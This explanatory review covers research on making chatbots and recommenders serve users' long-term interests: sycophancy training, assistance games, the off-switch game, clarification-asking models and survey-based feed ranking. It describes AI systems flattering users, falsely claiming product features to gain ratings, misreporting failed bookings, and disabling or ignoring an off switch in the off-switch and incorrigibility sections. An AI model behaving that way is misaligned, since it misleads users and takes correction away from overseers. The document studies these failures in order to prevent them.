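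The case against short-term ratings is strongest for personal advice, where the experiments show that people prefer answers that distort their judgement. It is weaker for the decline of skills, because a blunt chatbot that writes a student's essay deprives the student of practice just as a flattering one does. Better ratings would solve that problem only if they also discouraged chatbots from doing students' work. Denton and colleagues accept that training on immediate approval is only one cause of the harms they list. Their paper reports no new experiment, and some of the studies it reviews found benefits, such as relief from loneliness and more confidence before a difficult conversation.

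A developer who trains for long-term welfare may also impose its own idea of a good life. To avoid paternalism, Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer an optional mode designed for long-term well-being, in which users choose whether the chatbot should carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them. The chatbot would have to explain its objections, and the user could overrule it. This would protect people who know they want to be challenged, but it would do less for those who already regard their flattering chatbot as objective, since they have no reason to switch.

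### The cost of standing firm

Developers could also train a chatbot to hold its position when users object. But *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make a model ignore users who are right.

Researchers tested four open models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. When a model answered a question correctly, they had the user suggest a wrong answer and ask whether the model was sure. When a model answered incorrectly, they gave it a reference note that supported the right answer. A good assistant would keep its answer in the first situation and change it in the second. Before any special training, three of the models gave up between 50% and 74% of their correct answers under pressure, and the fourth gave up 17%. Given the supporting note, the models corrected between 54% and 64% of their mistakes.

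The researchers then trained each model to resist pressure, separately on four sets of questions. Resistance improved in 12 of the 16 cases, but in 9 of those 12 the model also became worse at accepting evidence. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking task, the share of correct answers abandoned under pressure fell by 33 percentage points, but the share of mistakes corrected after the model was given a reference note fell by 54 points. If such a model initially got 63 of 100 questions right, and users pressed it without reason on those and offered good evidence on the other 37, the training would save about 21 correct answers and lose about 20 corrections, a net gain of about one.

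The trade-off is not inevitable. On questions about little-known people and works, the same model improved in both respects. Training on both skills together helped further, though 7 of the 16 cases still failed to improve in both. This study did not test much larger commercial models, which may separate the two skills better.

Ma and colleagues also presented the same reference notes to the models as the user's opinion, by putting "I think" in front of them. All four models then corrected fewer of their mistakes, with average drops of 7 to 15 percentage points. So the models that yielded most easily to a user's unsupported doubts were less willing to accept good evidence when it came from the user.

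## Can an agent that is unsure what the user wants learn to serve the user?

A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings aims for approval. Stuart Russell's research group at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes that an agent should instead treat approval, clicks and even the objective its designers wrote down as evidence about a goal it does not know for certain. Such an agent has a reason to ask questions and accept correction, because both help it learn what the user wants.

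### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out the group's basic model, the assistance game, under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". It works as follows:

1. The person has a reward function, which the agent cannot see. The agent starts with a probability for each reward function the person might have.
2. The person and the agent each choose an action, and each sees what the other did.
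3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the person's reward function.
4. The agent updates its probabilities in light of what the person did, and the game continues.

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, the agent watches someone who acts as if alone and works out which reward function would make that behaviour best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as if alone is generally not the best way to teach the agent.

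In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while an agent watches. The agent then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she ignored the agent, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The agent, starting with no idea of her tastes, would conclude that she probably prefers staples by a good margin and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the agent infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

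*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that even a perfectly rational action by the user can leave the agent in doubt if it fits more than one goal. Suppose a vegetarian would pick at random between the two meatless dishes on a menu, and someone who eats everything would pick at random among all four. If the agent considers the two kinds of diner equally likely, a meatless order raises the probability that the diner is vegetarian only to two thirds, but the agent could find out by asking.

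### Treating the stated objective as evidence

Designers usually write a reward function instead of leaving the agent to learn one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent should interpret that function by considering the situations the designers had in mind.

In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly, keeping to dirt paths and off the grass. She tests it only on dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward function does not cover, and if it follows the function exactly as written, it drives straight into the lava.

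The alternative robot assumes that designers tend to choose a reward function that works well, by their true standards, in the environment they are designing for. In symbols,

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the true value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at this job. Alice's training environment had no lava, so she would have written the same function whether she hated lava or did not mind it. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from her function, and remains as unsure about it as it was before.

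Uncertainty alone may not keep the robot safe. Suppose it thinks a shortcut across lava has a 90% chance of being harmless and gaining 2, and a 10% chance of losing 10. The expected value of crossing is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8, so a robot that maximises the average will cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the method with risk-averse planning, for example by judging each route by the worst result the robot considers plausible. In their simulations, the risk-averse robot went round the lava. When two sensors that had always agreed in training began to disagree, it headed for a target that both recognised.

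The same reasoning could apply to a news app. If its designers chose clicks as the reward when all its headlines were honest, their choice is weak evidence of what they would want once clickbait appears. An agent that took this into account would not trust a high click rate on an unfamiliar style of headline. However, it might also avoid unfamiliar stories that readers would have loved, and it would need a record of what the designers had in mind.

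### When is it worth asking first?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an agent gains by letting a person stop it. The agent can act at once, propose the action and let the person decide, or switch itself off, which has a utility of 0.

Suppose an assistant is considering an action that is worth +10 to the user with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Acting at once gives 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 on average. If the assistant asks first, a reliable user allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, which raises the average to 0.6 × 10 = 6. Asking adds 3.2, which is the expected harm that the user prevents (0.4 × 8).

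Now suppose the user misjudges the action with probability e. The user then allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so asking gives

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 8 × e = 6 − 9.2e

| User's error rate | Value of asking | Value of acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 35% | 2.8 (slightly less than acting) | 2.8 |
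| 50% | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Asking stops paying once e exceeds 3.2 / 9.2, or about 35%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks its proposed action could be good or bad. Deferring helps because the person's decision depends on whether the action is good. If lightning stopped the assistant 40% of the time regardless of the action's value, waiting would have an expected value of only 0.6 × 2.8 = 1.68.

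The agent's confidence matters as much as the user's reliability. If the assistant is 95% sure that the action is worth +10, acting at once gives 9.1 and asking gives 9.5 − 9.9e, where e is the user's error rate, so asking is better only if the user errs less than about 4% of the time. An agent that learns more about its user will therefore defer less. This can be sensible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But deferring less is dangerous if the agent's confidence is misplaced.

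Designers could make the agent less confident than the evidence warrants, but it would then serve the user less well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows with the number of actions the agent can choose from. They also point out that in their model the agent learns only from the person's decision. If it had other sources of information, an agent might gain by disabling its off switch, consulting those sources and then deciding for itself.

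Later work has extended the model to other kinds of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any pattern of beliefs and irrationality, and shows that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a person of limited rationality who sends the agent messages about their preferences. They again find that the agent will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility.

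### Can behaviour reveal what the user wants?

Burr and colleagues ask whether such an agent would align with a person's impulsive or reflective decision-making system, and whether its uncertainty would be enough to make it act well.

Suppose an agent assumes that a reader either values gossip and clicks on it 70% of the time, or does not value it and clicks 30% of the time. If the agent starts out thinking these equally likely, five clicks in a row make the odds 69 to 1 that the reader values gossip. But suppose the agent also considers a third possibility, that the reader regrets gossip but finds it hard to resist, and so also clicks 70% of the time. However many clicks it sees, the agent cannot tell this reader from one who values gossip, so it stays uncertain and has a reason to ask.

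An assistance game can allow for a user's impulses only if its designers include that possibility in the agent's model. An agent that is unsure only between wrong alternatives soon becomes confident in one of them.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the difficulty goes deeper. They describe a person's behaviour as the product of a reward function and a "planner", which is whatever turns wants into actions, biases included. A reader who always opens gossip might then be:

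- someone who wants gossip and is good at getting what they want;
- someone who hates gossip and reliably does the opposite of what they want;
- someone who wants nothing at all and opens gossip by reflex.

All three descriptions fit the behaviour perfectly, and watching the reader in more situations would not show which is right, because each description can be extended to cover whatever the reader does next. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour, given a suitable planner.

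Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with such problems, does not work here. The second description is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses the sign of both the reward function and the planner. The third may be simpler than the truth, because a realistic account of a person has to include many details about their biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this step in their argument is partly informal, because nobody has a precise definition of a reasonable account.

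Yet people often agree about one another's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone. Their result therefore still allows an agent to learn what users want, but designers have to supply some of the assumptions and should be ready to defend them.

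Asking questions does not remove this need, because an answer is behaviour too. The answer "I regret reading gossip" is evidence of regret only if people usually answer sincerely and know how they feel. That is still safer to assume than that every click expresses a considered wish. Cases where people disagree about what is rational are harder, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that such judgements vary between cultures and even within one person.

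Some researchers design assistants that don't infer the user's goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) proposes one that tries to bring people quickly to points where they have many choices. In programming, the assistant writes the predictable stretches of code and leaves the design decisions to the person. The method suits routine code but would be hard to apply to a news feed, where the most predictable next click may be the one the reader regrets.

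The standard assistance game also assumes that the person's reward function stays fixed, so it does not settle whether an agent should serve Bob as he naturally is or the conspiracy theorist the agent could turn him into.

### What if the agent's own model is wrong?

An agent that underestimates its user will defer too little. In the earlier example, suppose the user errs only 5% of the time but the assistant estimates 40%. It will act without asking, and the user will get 2.8 on average instead of 5.5.

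*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a worse case, in which the agent represents what people value incorrectly. The agent can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky option that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows what the risky option is worth and can advise the agent. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which causes the agent to value the −50 outcome at +54. An agent with this error takes the risky option whatever the person advises, because it expects at least 2 either way.

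This leads to disaster 5% of the time, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the average is about −1, so the person would be better off without the agent. Adding an off switch that the agent can ignore does not help, because the faulty agent has no incentive to obey it.

If the designers instead hard-code the agent to stop on command, the person can recommend the safe option and stop any agent that heads for the risky one. The average result is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But this protection also fails if the agent can reach the risky option by a route where nobody can stop it.

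A defender of the Berkeley approach could reply that the agent should also be uncertain about whether its reward function contains mistakes. Carey answers that the agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is far too much to compute, and that the shortcuts that make the computation feasible could also contain errors. This is a good argument for a simple, well-tested stop command that does not depend on what the agent has learned. It is not an argument against also making the agent uncertain, since the 90% of agents without the error still benefit from the person's advice.

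### Users who want different things

Burr and colleagues conclude that the Berkeley approach would not work for a ride-hailing app, because the agent must favour the driver or the passenger at the other's expense. They are right about the fare, but the agent could still learn other things about both people, such as which pickup point suits them.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to several people. The designer has to choose how to combine their interests, such as by maximising the sum of everyone's rewards or the reward of whoever does worst. People whose interests differ may also gain by misleading the agent.

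Suppose the agent sets the fare halfway between what the driver and the passenger ask for. The driver wants 20 and the passenger wants 10, so honest answers give 15. If the driver asks for 30, the fare rises to 20. The passenger can bring it back to 15 by asking for 0, but the agent would then be wrong about what each of them wants.

Better rules do not fully solve this problem. Fickinger and colleagues consider cases where people care much less about the demonstrations they give the agent than about what it does afterwards. They use a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to show that any non-random rule that gives everyone a best strategy regardless of what others do must either restrict the agent to two outcomes or let one person decide.

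Users have less reason to mislead the agent when they lose something by doing so. Suppose a housemate values an evening of jazz at 10, pop at 6 and metal at 0. Jazz has no chance of winning, so the housemate pretends to like pop best in order to defeat metal. If the agent simply asks, the housemate loses nothing by lying. If the agent learns by letting each housemate choose the music for two evenings, the housemate has to choose pop over jazz to keep up the pretence, and loses 4 each evening, or 8 in total. That is more than the 6 the housemate gains if the agent then chooses the music for one evening, but much less than the gain if the agent chooses for a year.

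Choices also reveal which option people like best but not how strongly they prefer it. Fickinger and colleagues show that an agent watching several perfectly rational people can therefore keep choosing an option with a lower total value, which would not happen with one person. In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) describe a special case with more than two possible outcomes in which honesty is everyone's best strategy and no single person decides the outcome, but the general problem remains open.

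### Building an assistant in Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues found a much faster method that also allowed for people who are not perfectly rational, but the games still had few possible goals.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a much larger problem, based on the building game Minecraft. An assistant helps a person build a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect one.

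An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it tried early in training were wrong. It helped slightly when Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded it only for its own blocks, but they warn that such an assistant could earn more reward by preventing the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the person's plan from choosing actions. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and the program uses these predictions to search through possible actions. To train it, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated builder. Simulations that only maximised reward built much faster than people do, so the researchers combined planning with imitation of real players, recorded in 18 sessions with five people.

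The table shows how three kinds of assistant performed with the simulated builder on houses they had not seen in training.

| Assistant | Builder's actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | n/a |
| Predicts the builder's next actions, like code autocomplete | 240 | 2% |
| Also trained to imitate an expert human helper | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, when it had built the walls too high and the player removed one extra block, it removed the rest.

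This is strong evidence that an assistance game can work with an enormous number of goals. But the players worked from an exact plan, so the experiment avoided the impulses and changing preferences that make a news reader hard to serve. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare their assistant with one trained through the full process of learning from human feedback, because that process does not easily fit the game.

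They suggest training chatbots in a similar way. One language model would play a user with a task hidden from the chatbot, and another, which could see the task, would judge whether the chatbot had completed it. A chatbot that fooled the user without completing the task would get little reward. This would remove the incentive to report a failed booking as a success, as long as the judge could check the booking.

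### Language models that ask

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the assistance game to conversation without extra training. When a request is ambiguous, the system has a language model list several things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much each answer would improve what it does next. It asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

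This differs from asking the question that reduces uncertainty most. Learning why a customer is travelling might remove a lot of uncertainty without changing which flight is best.

The system also considers whether the user could correct a mistake. In the earlier example, suppose answering a question lowers the user's utility by 0.5, and the user can undo a bad action, which reduces their loss from 8 to 1. Asking a reliable user gives 6 − 0.5 = 5.5, while acting and accepting correction gives 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6. The assistant should therefore act first, but it should ask if the action is one the user can't undo, such as a non-refundable booking.

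On household planning tasks, the system satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions. It asked roughly a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions when set to reason for longer, so more reasoning does not by itself make a model check what the user meant.

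Other tests also suggest that models ask users too few questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with missing information and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Newer models have since replaced all three. Models must also give a good answer after the clarification, which *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies as the remaining bottleneck.

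Language models played the users in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' experiments, and a poor simulation of a user can harm an assistant's training. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) compared models of different sizes as simulated users. In eight conversations checked by hand, a model with 7 billion parameters always answered in line with what the user was supposed to want, but one with 3 billion did so only once. An assistant trained with the smaller model gave worse answers and missed more of the requests that needed a clarifying question. A useful question earns little reward if the simulated user replies with nonsense.

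Somebody must also decide how heavily to penalize the assistant for asking a question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user set this penalty, and *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains an assistant to follow penalties written in its prompt. An operator that earns a commission on impulsive bookings could set the penalty so high that the assistant never asks users to confirm a booking.

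The method thus assumes that the operator wants the agent to serve the user. If the operator instead rewards the agent for the operator's revenue, the agent has no uncertainty about its goal. Learning what the user wants then helps the agent only insofar as those wants predict what the user will buy.

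## Does asking users what they want work better than watching what they do?

An operator can change the feedback an agent learns from without changing how it learns. A recommender that learns from clicks could also use what people say about the posts they see, how often they return over the following months, or what they think of a purchase after it arrives. Platforms that use such signals mostly add them to engagement data instead of replacing it, because people's answers and behaviour each provide information that the other lacks.

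### Adding survey answers to the ranking

The usual method starts with a short question about a small random sample of posts, such as whether a video was worth the viewer's time. Since most posts never get an answer, the platform trains a model on the answers it has. The model then predicts what any user would say about any post, just as other models predict clicks, and the ranking formula gains a term:

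Score = P(click) + w × P(user would say the post was worth their time)

The operator chooses w, the weight of the survey. In this invented example, doubling the weight reverses the order of two posts.

| Post | Chance of a click | Chance of "worth my time" | Score if w = 0.1 | Score if w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity gossip | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Guide to renting a flat | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

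The two posts tie at w = 0.15, where the guide's better survey answers exactly make up for its fewer clicks.

Real predictions are much less sharp. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a one-day workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, universities and other organisations. Five of the platforms already used surveys of this kind. One reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's actual answers. The predictions of a model this weak stay close to the average. If it gave the two posts 0.48 and 0.52 instead of 0.30 and 0.70, the operator would need a weight above 1.5 to put the guide first. Such a model may still improve a feed on average over thousands of posts, but it poorly predicts what one person will think of one post.

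The wording of a survey also affects the answers. Workshop participants had often found large differences between the answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" People rarely choose anything below 4 on five-point scales, so YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three favourable options in between.

### Do better signals keep people coming back?

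Operators care a lot about retention, or whether people keep using the service. Ranking posts by predicted engagement raises retention. Twitter users kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that other signals can raise retention further. Their best public evidence is for quality scores, which paid raters or automatic classifiers give to a post regardless of who sees it.

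YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. After three weeks, people were watching 0.5% less. After three months, viewing had recovered and was increasing relative to a comparison group. Facebook ran the opposite test by removing many of the quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active.

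Platforms usually test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. An operator that relied only on such tests might have rejected YouTube's change and adopted Facebook's, and both decisions would have reduced the time users spent on its platform in the long run. Some of the alignment gap may therefore come from operators judging changes too early, and they could close that part of the gap without giving up long-term income.

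There was less evidence on surveys. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this. Facebook had found that adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12% in 15 days, but that result doesn't show whether people came back.

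Meta has since published a direct test. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three questions on a video feed in 18 countries, with at least 58,000 answers to each. The questions were whether the video matched the viewer's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more like it. The researchers added each set of answers to a model that predicted whether the user would return the next day. The answers about returning raised the model's accuracy from 78% to 83%, while the other two sets made no significant difference.

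For 14 days, Meta then moved videos up or down in the feed using predicted answers to the question about returning. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error of 0.026, and reported content fell by about 1.4%. Three extra sessions in every 10,000 may matter to a company of Meta's size, but they are little evidence of whether users were better off.

Of the three questions, "worth your time" comes closest to asking about the user's own benefit, but it did not help predict whether users returned the next day. Videos that are worth people's time may still bring them back over months. An operator that chooses its survey by how well it predicts retention will drop that question and keep the one about its own goal. Asking users aligns the agent more closely with them only if the operator asks about their benefit and gives the answers weight even when they don't predict use.

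### Feeds ranked by the user's values

Platforms could also ask people what matters to them in general instead of asking about one post at a time. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues did this with people's own X feeds in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (CHI 2026). They used the same list of 19 basic values as Epstein and colleagues. A language model, GPT-4o, scored each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expressed each value. Users gave each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the program multiplied each score by its weight and added up the results. For someone who set caring at 1 and wealth at −0.5, a post that scored 4 for caring and 2 for wealth got 4 − 1 = 3. The feed showed the posts with the highest totals first.

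GPT-4o's scores were accurate enough for the purpose. On posts that several people had also scored, they differed from the average human score by 0.95 points, while a single human scorer differed from the rest by 1.07.

In the first experiment, 141 American users filled in a questionnaire about their values. A browser extension then collected about 270 posts from each person's feed, and the researchers used these to make two lists of 20. One list kept X's order, and the other started with the posts that best expressed one of the person's four most important values. Participants saw the lists side by side without labels and said which contained more of that value. They were right in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. They did best with values that are easy to spot, such as caring (90%), and no better than chance with the value of not upsetting others (47%).

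In the second experiment, 250 users set the weights themselves with sliders and then tried to pick out the feed they had designed. Those who had moved one slider were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who had moved several.

These figures show that the controls have a visible effect, but not that people prefer the resulting feed or benefit from it, since someone could recognise a feed full of nature conservation and still find it dull. Nobody used the new feed for longer than one session. The drop to 61.5% is also a practical problem, because most people hold several values and would want to set more than one slider.

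The order of posts in the feeds users designed was almost unrelated to X's order (rank correlation 0.06). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. But their formula ignores whether a post is funny, comes from a friend or concerns the user's favourite sport, so it would also heavily reorder a feed the user loved. People's slider settings were only moderately related to their questionnaire answers (average correlation 0.39), so what people value in life is apparently an imperfect guide to what they want to read.

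### Feedback that arrives later

Users click and answer surveys within moments of seeing a post. Agarwal and colleagues use a slower signal, which is when users come back. In their model, a visit makes further visits more likely, for a short while if the content appealed to impulse and for much longer if it was useful. They can therefore estimate utility from how long the effect lasts.

Suppose a gossip video leads to 0.3 extra visits the next day, and the effect halves each day after that, for a total of 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.075 + … = 0.6 extra visits. A language lesson leads to 0.1 extra visits the next day, but its effect fades by 10% a day, for a total of 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 1 extra visit. An operator that looks only at the next day will favour the gossip, while one that looks at the longer-term effect will favour the lesson.

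The method relies on impulses fading quickly, so a lasting habit would wrongly count as usefulness. Some good services also give people no reason to return soon. Burr and colleagues point out that a search engine succeeds when the user finds the right link and leaves.

For chatbots, developers could wait until users have seen the consequences of the advice before collecting ratings. Waiting is slow, and letting people suffer from bad advice for the sake of training data is hard to justify, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate the consequences. In their main test, a chatbot advises a shopper who must choose one of three products or none. The chatbot can see a table of features and prices that is hidden from the shopper. The shopper's utility is:

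- 0 for buying nothing;
- −1 for buying a product that lacks the feature they need;
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid. Someone who pays $1,000 when a suitable product costs $800 therefore scores 0.8.

Suppose the shopper wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. A chatbot that claims one of them does might get five stars at the end of the conversation and one star after the television arrives. A chatbot that says none of them does might get three stars at first and four later, when the shopper realises it saved them from buying the wrong television. The shopper's utility is −1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so only the later ratings rank the two chatbots correctly.

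Liang and colleagues trained small open models on 10,000 comparisons for each task, with a larger language model playing the shopper. When the simulated shopper gave feedback right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily during training while utility fell below zero. When the shopper learned how the purchase had turned out before giving feedback, both rose, and utility ended above zero. In one example, the shopper asked for an 8K television. A model trained on immediate feedback claimed that two products had the feature when neither did, while one trained on later feedback said that none of the products had it. Liang and colleagues also tested the models online with real people, who made better choices and were more satisfied when they used the models trained on later feedback.

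The simulation does not have to be perfect. A shopper's expectations depend on what the chatbot has told them, so a chatbot rewarded for high expectations learns to exaggerate. If the program that simulates the outcome never sees the conversation, the chatbot cannot improve the simulated outcome by talking, so errors in the simulation make the feedback less accurate but do not reward lying.

Simulating consequences works best when they are matters of fact, such as whether a television has a certain feature. It is much harder to simulate what happens after someone follows advice to leave their partner. A shopper who learns only about the product they bought may also never find out that a cheaper one would have met their needs.

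When chatbots give personal advice, Anderson and colleagues propose asking real users days or weeks later whether they regret what they did or have made progress towards their goals. Critics object that the answers would be few and noisy, and that the follow-ups would give companies an excuse to collect intimate information. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult, and want follow-ups to be voluntary and to collect as little as possible. They would first use the answers to evaluate chatbots, and would train on them only once the measures have proved reliable.

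### Pauses, limits and variety

Better feedback from users changes what the agent offers, but it does not stop someone from watching one more video on impulse. Operators can also interrupt the cycle with what Burr and colleagues describe as negative feedback, which counteracts growth in use as a thermostat counteracts a rise in temperature. For example, an operator could reduce the rewards an app offers to vulnerable users or limit how long they spend on it.

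Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a user who acts both on impulse and deliberately shows why the type of interruption matters. The user in the earlier example wants five items on average, gains 0.5 from each, and loses 1 from every item watched on impulse after that. The table compares a fixed limit of five items with a pause after the fifth, when the user decides deliberately whether to continue.

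| Chance that an item triggers impulsive viewing | Utility with no interruption | Utility with a limit of five items | Utility with a pause after five items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

The limit makes the user worse off with the less tempting feed, because it also applies on days when they want more than five items. With the more tempting feed, it does much more good than harm. The pause helps with both feeds because it stops only the viewing that the user does not want. This assumes that the pause makes people think, but many will learn to tap past it.

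An operator may benefit from offering breaks too. *Learning to Suggest Breaks (2022)* uses a model in which interest declines during extended use, so a rest can increase long-term engagement. But a break timed to maximize later use may come well after the user would have liked to stop.

Burr and colleagues suggest that a recommender could counter polarisation by occasionally showing people a wider range of opinions, but they give two reasons for caution. Members of a minority may value a space where they can talk without meeting hostile views. Some experiments have also found that corrections strengthen the beliefs they contradict, though researchers dispute how common this is. The results of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge give little support to the second worry, but they suggest that variety can make a feed slightly worse for the user.

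### Is it paternalistic to help users stop?

Burr and colleagues propose two questions that distinguish otherwise similar nudges: does the nudge raise or lower the user's autonomy, meaning their ability to govern their own behaviour, and does it raise or lower their utility?

| Design | Autonomy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt to reconsider before sharing an angry post | Rises, because the user decides deliberately | Rises if the user would have regretted the post |
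| A daily limit that the user sets | Rises if the user wants to cut down | Rises if the limit suits the user |
| Like counts hidden by default | Falls, because the operator decides for the user | Rises for users whom comparison makes unhappy |
| Opposing opinions added to the feed | Rises if the user learns of views they had not considered | May fall, because the posts are often unpleasant |
| A fixed limit that nobody can override | Falls | Rises or falls, depending on how tempting the feed is |

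The first column is open to dispute because philosophers define autonomy differently. Harry Frankfurt holds that people are autonomous when they act on desires they endorse on reflection. A limit someone sets in the morning can therefore make them more autonomous in the evening, even though it blocks what they feel like doing then. Other philosophers emphasise the real opportunities people's surroundings give them, which makes a varied feed more important and a limit harder to justify.

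Critics call these designs paternalistic because an operator that sides with the user's reflective self has to decide what that self wants. Burr and colleagues cite the objection that even the mildest design, prompting users to reflect, treats people as if they could not deliberate without help.

Defenders reply that an app without such designs is not neutral, because autoplay and endless feeds also influence what people do. Anderson and colleagues add that their well-being mode for chatbots would be optional. They concede that an optional mode is still somewhat paternalistic, since defaults and labels steer people. They want auditors to examine those too.

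This is a good defence of prompts that users can dismiss and limits they set for themselves, but a weaker defence of defaults, because few people change them. An internal Meta document, which Cunningham and colleagues quote from a court case, reports that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to choose to do so, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. The company's choice of default therefore determined whether about a third of users saw like counts. Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few per cent of their users used any ranking control apart from following accounts, though one had increased participation up to tenfold with methods such as making a control easier to find. Laws that require platforms to offer controls will therefore help few people unless they also cover defaults.

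The benefit may be small too. When Instagram hid likes, reports of people comparing themselves unfavourably with others fell by 2%, and general well-being did not change.

### When the answers mislead

People who answer surveys or use controls may differ from those who don't. Facebook found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But a model that used signals such as closing a post raised "worth your time" scores by 3.3%, so a rare signal can be useful. In the *Retentive Relevance* study, Bakhshi and colleagues gave extra weight to answers from the kinds of users who seldom responded, based on characteristics such as age, region and activity. This corrects for differences that a company records, but not for unrecorded ones, such as patience.

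When asked what they want, people may also describe the person they would like to be, such as someone who watches documentaries. If the agent then recommends documentaries, they may close the app. In such cases, clicks are better evidence than surveys, at least of what people will use.

Some answers are mistaken, such as the higher ratings that participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments gave to flattering advice. Asking them more often would have repeated the error, but asking them later might have caught it if events had shown the advice to be wrong.

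People also have a reason to manipulate survey scores once the scores affect what people see. Users already report or block posts strategically to make them less visible to others, and some platforms limit how much one person's reports can count. Operators can also choose questions that produce the answers they want. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers agreed with its other measures of misinformation. That may have been a sensible way to find a useful question, but it also let the company present its own judgement as what its users wanted.

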